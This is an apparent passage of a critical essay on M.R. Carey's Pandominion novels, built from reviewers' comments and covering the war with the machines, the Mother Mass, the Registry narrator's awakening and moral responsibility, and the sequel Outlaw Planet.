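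Several reviewers describe the two sides as much alike. Cheryl Morgan writes in Salon Futura that each wants to destroy the other utterly, and according to SFFWorld, both are developing weapons that could kill off the enemy across the multiverse. On Goodreads, Anna says that both are looking for a doomsday weapon, and Khalid Abdul-Mumin says that both turn to "genocidal measures", each for its own reasons. There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, but none of the four reviewers names a machine weapon of this kind or explains how it would work. The Pandominion has five named projects and a budget, and it makes an actual attempt with Strange Attractor.

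Library Journal describes the Ansurrection as a threat that seeks to eradicate the Pandominion "by whatever means necessary". This seems to be clearer evidence, but it should not count for much because the reviewer may have accidentally reversed a sentence from the publisher's blurb for *Infinity Gate*. That blurb, which BingeBooks reproduces, uses the same phrase but says the Pandominion will eradicate the machines, however many human lives are lost.

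The machines' actions are much better established than their motives. Very Public Sociologist's *the multiplicities of infinity gate* (2024) mentions the over-the-top weapons they use to butcher the Pandominion's forces, and likens the effect to anime or a comic strip. The destruction of the Bivouacs is hard to take so lightly, because it killed billions of people, including civilians. No single act by the Pandominion has a comparable death toll, partly because nobody could count the machines it destroyed.

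Still, a few facts count in the machines' favour. The narrator calls their assaults on the Bivouacs "counter-attacks", and the Bivouacs were military worlds. The planners also feared that Eraser would give the machines the idea of planet-breaking bombs, so the machines had presumably not used any, although they could have built them as fast as the Pandominion. Such bombs would have been very useful to an enemy determined to exterminate everyone. This doesn't prove that the machines were holding back, since they may not have thought of the bombs or needed them.

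If Julie is right that the machines took the soldiers for animals, they may not have known that there was a people to exterminate, and may have seen the killing as more like destroying a wasps' nest than fighting a war. The Pandominion could also say that it was only destroying what it considers equipment. But both sides had reason to know better. Dromishel had studied how the machines think in order to stop them thinking, and the machines had sent the spy Dulcie to live among organic people.

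The evidence may also be lopsided because the narrator draws on surviving records for its portrait of Baxemides, and the machines have no officials who would leave such records. A collective that shares its thoughts could decide to exterminate an enemy without holding a meeting. On the current evidence, the case against the Pandominion is stronger, because it intended to destroy every machine and tried to do so. The machines certainly killed billions, but the claim that they meant to kill everyone rests on reviewers' summaries.

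## How the war ends and what follows

The fugitives who gather around Rupshe at the end of *Infinity Gate* have no army and no standing with either empire, so they cannot broker a truce. Rupshe plans to bypass both empires and ask the Mother Mass for help. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Echo of Worlds*, the Mother Mass could end the war in an instant, but it has been neutral for eons.

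### The search for the Mother Mass

Reviewers describe the Mother Mass in different ways. Di Filippo calls it "a sentient godlike planet". Cheryl Morgan is more exact in Salon Futura, describing it as a single enormous organism that inhabits a planet, not quite a living planet itself. Maria Haskins, in Psychopomp, wonders if it is moss.

The Pandominion has tried to communicate with the Mother Mass before, and people died. Julie, on Goodreads, explains that the Mother Mass was trying to understand them and their small minds were too fragile to survive the attempt. It seems to have meant no harm. Its interest in other minds apparently caused the deaths, whereas the two empires kill because neither sees a mind in the other. Asking for its help is therefore dangerous even if it turns out to be friendly.

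The group first has to find it, and only the upper ranks of the Pandominion know its coordinates. They start their search from the ruins of Lagos, on a world with no Registry number. Lata, also on Goodreads, identifies this world as Rupshe and Hadiz's own. The group brings back supplies or information from each trip, but Moon knows that the Cielo will eventually trace them to their base.

The group splits into pairs for these missions. Moon and Essien, the two former soldiers, do much of the fighting, and Morgan writes that Essien becomes something of a conscience for Moon. One of the targets is probably a redoubt, a fortified office building, because Di Filippo quotes a long description of one and it would be a sensible place to look for an official secret. The redoubt in that passage stands in the sea like a battleship welded to the surface, with about a thousand soldiers inside to deal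 with intruders.

Paz and Dulcie go to a universe nobody knew about and meet humans close to extinction. Di Filippo found this episode touching. Levi Hobbs may have had it in mind when he complained that the novel sometimes turns less advanced peoples into ugly caricatures, though he doesn't say which ones. If he is right, that is an awkward fault in a story about learning to recognise strangers.

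### The second plan

The group meets the Mother Mass but evidently does not get the quick rescue it wanted. In Di Filippo's account, many things go wrong until the only hope is a "wild-eyed Plan B", which requires immense sacrifices from everyone. Morgan says the heroes avert the final catastrophe but billions of innocent people still die. If the godlike Mother Mass had agreed to stop the war at once, it should have been able to save most of them, so it must have refused, or helped too little or too late. It may still have some part in the second plan.

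Reviewers take care not to give that plan away. Haskins reveals that Orso Vemmet, the petty official who never wanted to be there, plays a big part in the endgame. Lata credits the resolution to "some incredibly difficult decisions" by Paz and Dulcie, without saying what they decide. The narrator of *Infinity Gate* is similarly vague, saying that Paz "made decisions" and that what she achieved mattered more than the work of any diplomat or leader of her time.

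It matters who makes the choice, even without the details. Paz comes from the Pandominion and Dulcie from the Ansurrection, so the people who settle the war include one from each side. The two are friends, and neither has any authority to settle it.

The narrator's awakening ends the war, but Paz helped to wake the narrator without meaning to, so she cannot have made her choice in order to end the war this way.

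### Who the narrator is

The narrator of *Echo of Worlds* is almost certainly the Registry. It remembers spending centuries as a thing, sequencing commands and doing calculations for people who barely knew it was there, and a few pages later it describes the Registry as doing very similar work.

Some of the reviews support this. Cindy, on Goodreads, describes a supercomputer that did all the calculations "to keep things humming along", without understanding their context, until it began to ask questions. She compares it to a child savant. Di Filippo lists the Registry among the new characters and calls it an AI superior even to Rupshe, but Morgan counts the Mother Mass as the only significant new character. They would both be right if the Registry had been telling the story from the start of the first book and only revealed itself in the second.

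None of these reviewers says outright that the Registry is the narrator. The narrator also played out wartime scenarios and reported on their outcomes, which doesn't quite fit the Registry's job of directing traffic, but an empire at war could easily have given its most powerful computer this extra work.

If the narrator is the Registry, the Pandominion's ban on untethered AIs looks even stranger. The empire outlawed machines like Rupshe while every citizen's safety depended on a more powerful one, which it treated as mere infrastructure. The idea behind the suppression wave would also have come from one of the narrator's makers, an ancestor of Kavak Dromishel.

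### What a tool can be guilty of

*Echo of Worlds* begins, "In the last days before I was born I plotted genocide." The narrator immediately qualifies this, saying that it took no part in a conspiracy and that nobody consulted its wishes. Other people made the decisions and gave the orders, and the narrator worked out the results.

Its part in the war was still enormous. The Registry sequenced every Step that the Pandominion made, so it must have put the invading troops on the machine worlds and delivered the virus meant to destroy the machines. But causing harm is not enough to make the narrator guilty. It had no idea at the time what it was doing and could not have refused, so the blame belongs to the people who gave the orders.

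This defence seems sound, although the narrator is not quite comfortable with it. It says "I" of the artefact as well as the self, and it wonders if it is splitting hairs. It accepts the artefact's history as its own, though it could have claimed that the artefact was something else, and that it was no more responsible for the artefact's actions than a child is for its parents' crimes. It may feel a duty to tell the truth about what people did with it, which would explain why it uses the word "genocide" before it says how little choice it had.

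The Pandominion used Essien as a weapon too, and rebuilt his body for the purpose. In *Infinity Gate*, the narrator says that he did "unspeakable things" for people who were cleverer and more ruthless than he was, and that these were much worse than anything he did for himself. But Essien understood his orders, so he can't claim he was only a tool, and in the second book he doesn't try to. Haskins describes him as full of guilt, and says a late scene in which he briefly encounters his own past left her sobbing.

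Once the narrator wakes, it can no longer use the excuse either. It remembers crying out with joy at becoming a self, and then it did something to whole universes that nobody had tried before. It says it meant no harm and would argue that it acted for the best. That is a weak defence, because Melusa Baxemides, who paid for the suppression wave, also believed she was saving her civilisation. The narrator points out that nobody consulted it when it was a tool, but it is hard to see how it could have consulted the inhabitants of all those universes before operating on them.

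The narrator also describes its role a little evasively. It calls the work surgery and says that surgery on that scale needs an immense knife: "Me. I am that knife." But a knife does not decide where to cut, and the narrator is calling itself an instrument just when it has stopped being one. A kinder reading is that Paz and Dulcie's decisions guided the operation, and that the narrator, after centuries of having no choice, was willing to be of use.

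### What kind of peace it is

The Pandominion does not survive as an empire. Di Filippo calls it "effectively dead" by the end, then corrects himself and says it turns into something else. The narrator calls its own awakening "the end of empire".

A Registry with a will of its own could refuse to move the Pandominion's armies, but the machines Step without its help. Refusing alone would have left the Pandominion's worlds defenceless, so to stop both sides the Registry had to do something that affected the machines as well. The talk of surgery suggests that it cut some of the connections between universes to keep the two sides apart.

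The narrator also says in *Infinity Gate* that its awakening ended "an uncountable infinity". In mathematics, a set is uncountable if no list, even an endless one, could include all its members, as with the points on a line. The narrator calls this the biggest kind of infinity, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there is always a bigger one. The phrase may mean that travellers can no longer reach an unlimited number of worlds. Or the narrator may be mocking the empire, since the war had already forced the Pandominion to realise that it was "not, after all, infinite, only very large".

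The separation cannot have been complete. The narrator says that the details of Hadiz's discovery are now a closely guarded secret across most of what used to be Pandominion space, and that anyone who wants them must apply to the planetary authorities. Many worlds have therefore survived, with governments that control the knowledge behind Stepping.

This evidence suggests that a stronger mind ends the war by imposing peace, probably by separating the two sides. Coexistence is easier to find within Rupshe's team. Ruxandra, on Goodreads, enjoyed the many kinds of collaboration between AIs and humanoids, but none of the reviewers describes a treaty or a moment when the Pandominion and the Ansurrection accept each other as selves. If there is no such moment, the narrator has stopped the fighting without correcting the mistake that made a settlement impossible. The machines' fate is the least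 clear part of the ending, although Rupshe's team had set out to save them too.

### Whether the ending works

Most readers like the ending. About 86 per cent of the roughly 4,460 people who had rated the novel on Goodreads gave it four or five stars. Haskins calls the conclusion "hard-won but satisfying", and Morgan praises how carefully Carey sets everything up from the beginning. Mike, on Goodreads, was struck that nothing in the first book goes to waste.

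One of the critics' two main complaints is that the Mother Mass does too little. Saif Shaikh found its storyline lacklustre and wondered why the book needed it, while Khalid Abdul-Mumin, who admired the ending, wanted more of that storyline. The Mother Mass seems to be there so that an easy solution can fail, which justifies its small part in the outcome. If a godlike planet had stopped the war on request, the heroes would have had nothing to do except ask, and the ending would have been much worse. Still, a mind that kills people by trying to understand them is one of the most interesting ideas in the book, and Carey could have given it more room even as part of a failed plan.

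The other complaint is that the ending is too quick. Cheng Bogdani thought the side missions went on for too long and the critical conflicts ended in "way too few words". Ruxandra was happy with how the characters ended up, though she found it a little too tidy. She was not at all happy with the resolution of what she calls "the systemic stuff". This criticism is harder to answer, because the book spends many pages explaining how the Pandominion's bureaucracy works and readers can reasonably want to know what replaces it.

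Readers also disagree about whether the solution comes out of nowhere. John Devlin saw perhaps a little too much *deus ex machina*. Kartik Narayanan thought the solution rational, and contrasted it with Peter F. Hamilton's *The Naked God*. The plot mostly supports Narayanan. The narrator announces on the first pages of the first book that its own awakening will end the empire, and the Registry has been working in the background since it detected Hadiz's experiments.

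Goshak makes a better objection, that most events in the novel make no real difference in the end. The narrator would disagree, since it could not have awakened without Hadiz, Essien and Paz, and the heroes' actions do matter a great deal. Their plans matter less, because they did not mean to wake the narrator and much of the book follows a search for somebody else's help.

### *Outlaw Planet*

Carey returned to the war's aftermath in *Outlaw Planet* (2025), which won the Philip K. Dick Award in 2026. *Infinity Gate* had failed to win it two years earlier. *Outlaw Planet* is a western about Elizabeth Indigo Sandpiper, a schoolteacher descended from dogs, whose country is fighting a war much like the American Civil War. After raiders kill Martha, the woman she loves, she joins a guerrilla band and becomes notorious as Dog-Bitch Bess.

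Bess has never heard of the Pandominion, so it takes some work to tell when her story happens. Salon Futura's review of *Outlaw Planet* places it some time after the revolution that Paz and her friends began. Kirkus Reviews adds that in Bess's distant past, a Pandominion strike team pursued rebels who wanted to bring back "the old government's policy of conquest". The old government had therefore gone before the chase, and the order of events is the war with the machines, the fall of the empire, the chase and, much later, Bess's story. Skiffy and Fanty's review mentions a multiversal war raging around the planet, but this may be the later conflict with the rebels rather than the war with the machines. Its reviewer had not realised that the book belonged to a series.

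The Pandominion still exists in some form, with soldiers and the ability to Step, but it now hunts people who want to conquer other Earths. These rebels call themselves True Imperials, according to Books, Bones & Buffy's review of *Outlaw Planet*, so some of the empire's supporters survived its fall. This partly answers Ruxandra, but it also suggests that she was right to find the settlement in *Echo of Worlds* incomplete.

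The soldiers end up stranded on Bess's world, which is dotted with tall white towers. The Hugo Book Club Blog explains that the towers keep resetting the inhabitants' minds so that their civil war starts again. The people responsible want to find out which species makes the best soldiers for a much larger war of their own. None of the reviewers says who these people are. The old Pandominion is an obvious suspect, because it recruited from many species and had a very large war to fight. If it was responsible, the experiment has continued even though both that war and the Pandominion have ended.

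It would also mean that the Pandominion's treatment of the machines had causes beyond its failure to see them as selves. The people under the towers are intelligent mammals, the kind of being the empire accepted as persons, yet the experimenters used them as test equipment. Bess's neighbours are no better. They enslave squirrels and rats, and the law does not recognise the nearly hairless people they call Pugfaces, who look like ordinary humans.

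Bess's gun, Wakeful Slim, is a relic of the planet's forgotten past. It can make its own bullets and use satellites to see who is coming, and it has a mind, which includes something of a dead man who once carried it. Skiffy and Fanty describes the gun sadly telling Bess that it has lost its memory, and Bess comforting it as best she can. Later, a Pugface girl offers to cure the amnesia if they recover some stolen tools.

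Slim, the gun, is in a worse position than the narrator was. The Registry knew nothing while the Pandominion used it for killing, but Slim is already a self when Bess fires it. The Hugo Book Club Blog writes that Bess and the gun both lose their moral compass, which assumes that the gun had one. If it did, it shares some responsibility for what they do together, although its makers built it to kill and it cannot remember any other life.

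Bess is in a similar position. Her grief is real and she chooses her own revenge, which the gentle Martha would never have wanted, but she takes it in a war that somebody else arranged to see how well she would fight. According to the publisher's synopsis on BingeBooks' *Outlaw Planet* page, once she knew "how badly she'd been used", she had to do something about it. She and her allies, including the gun, set out to undo some of the damage.
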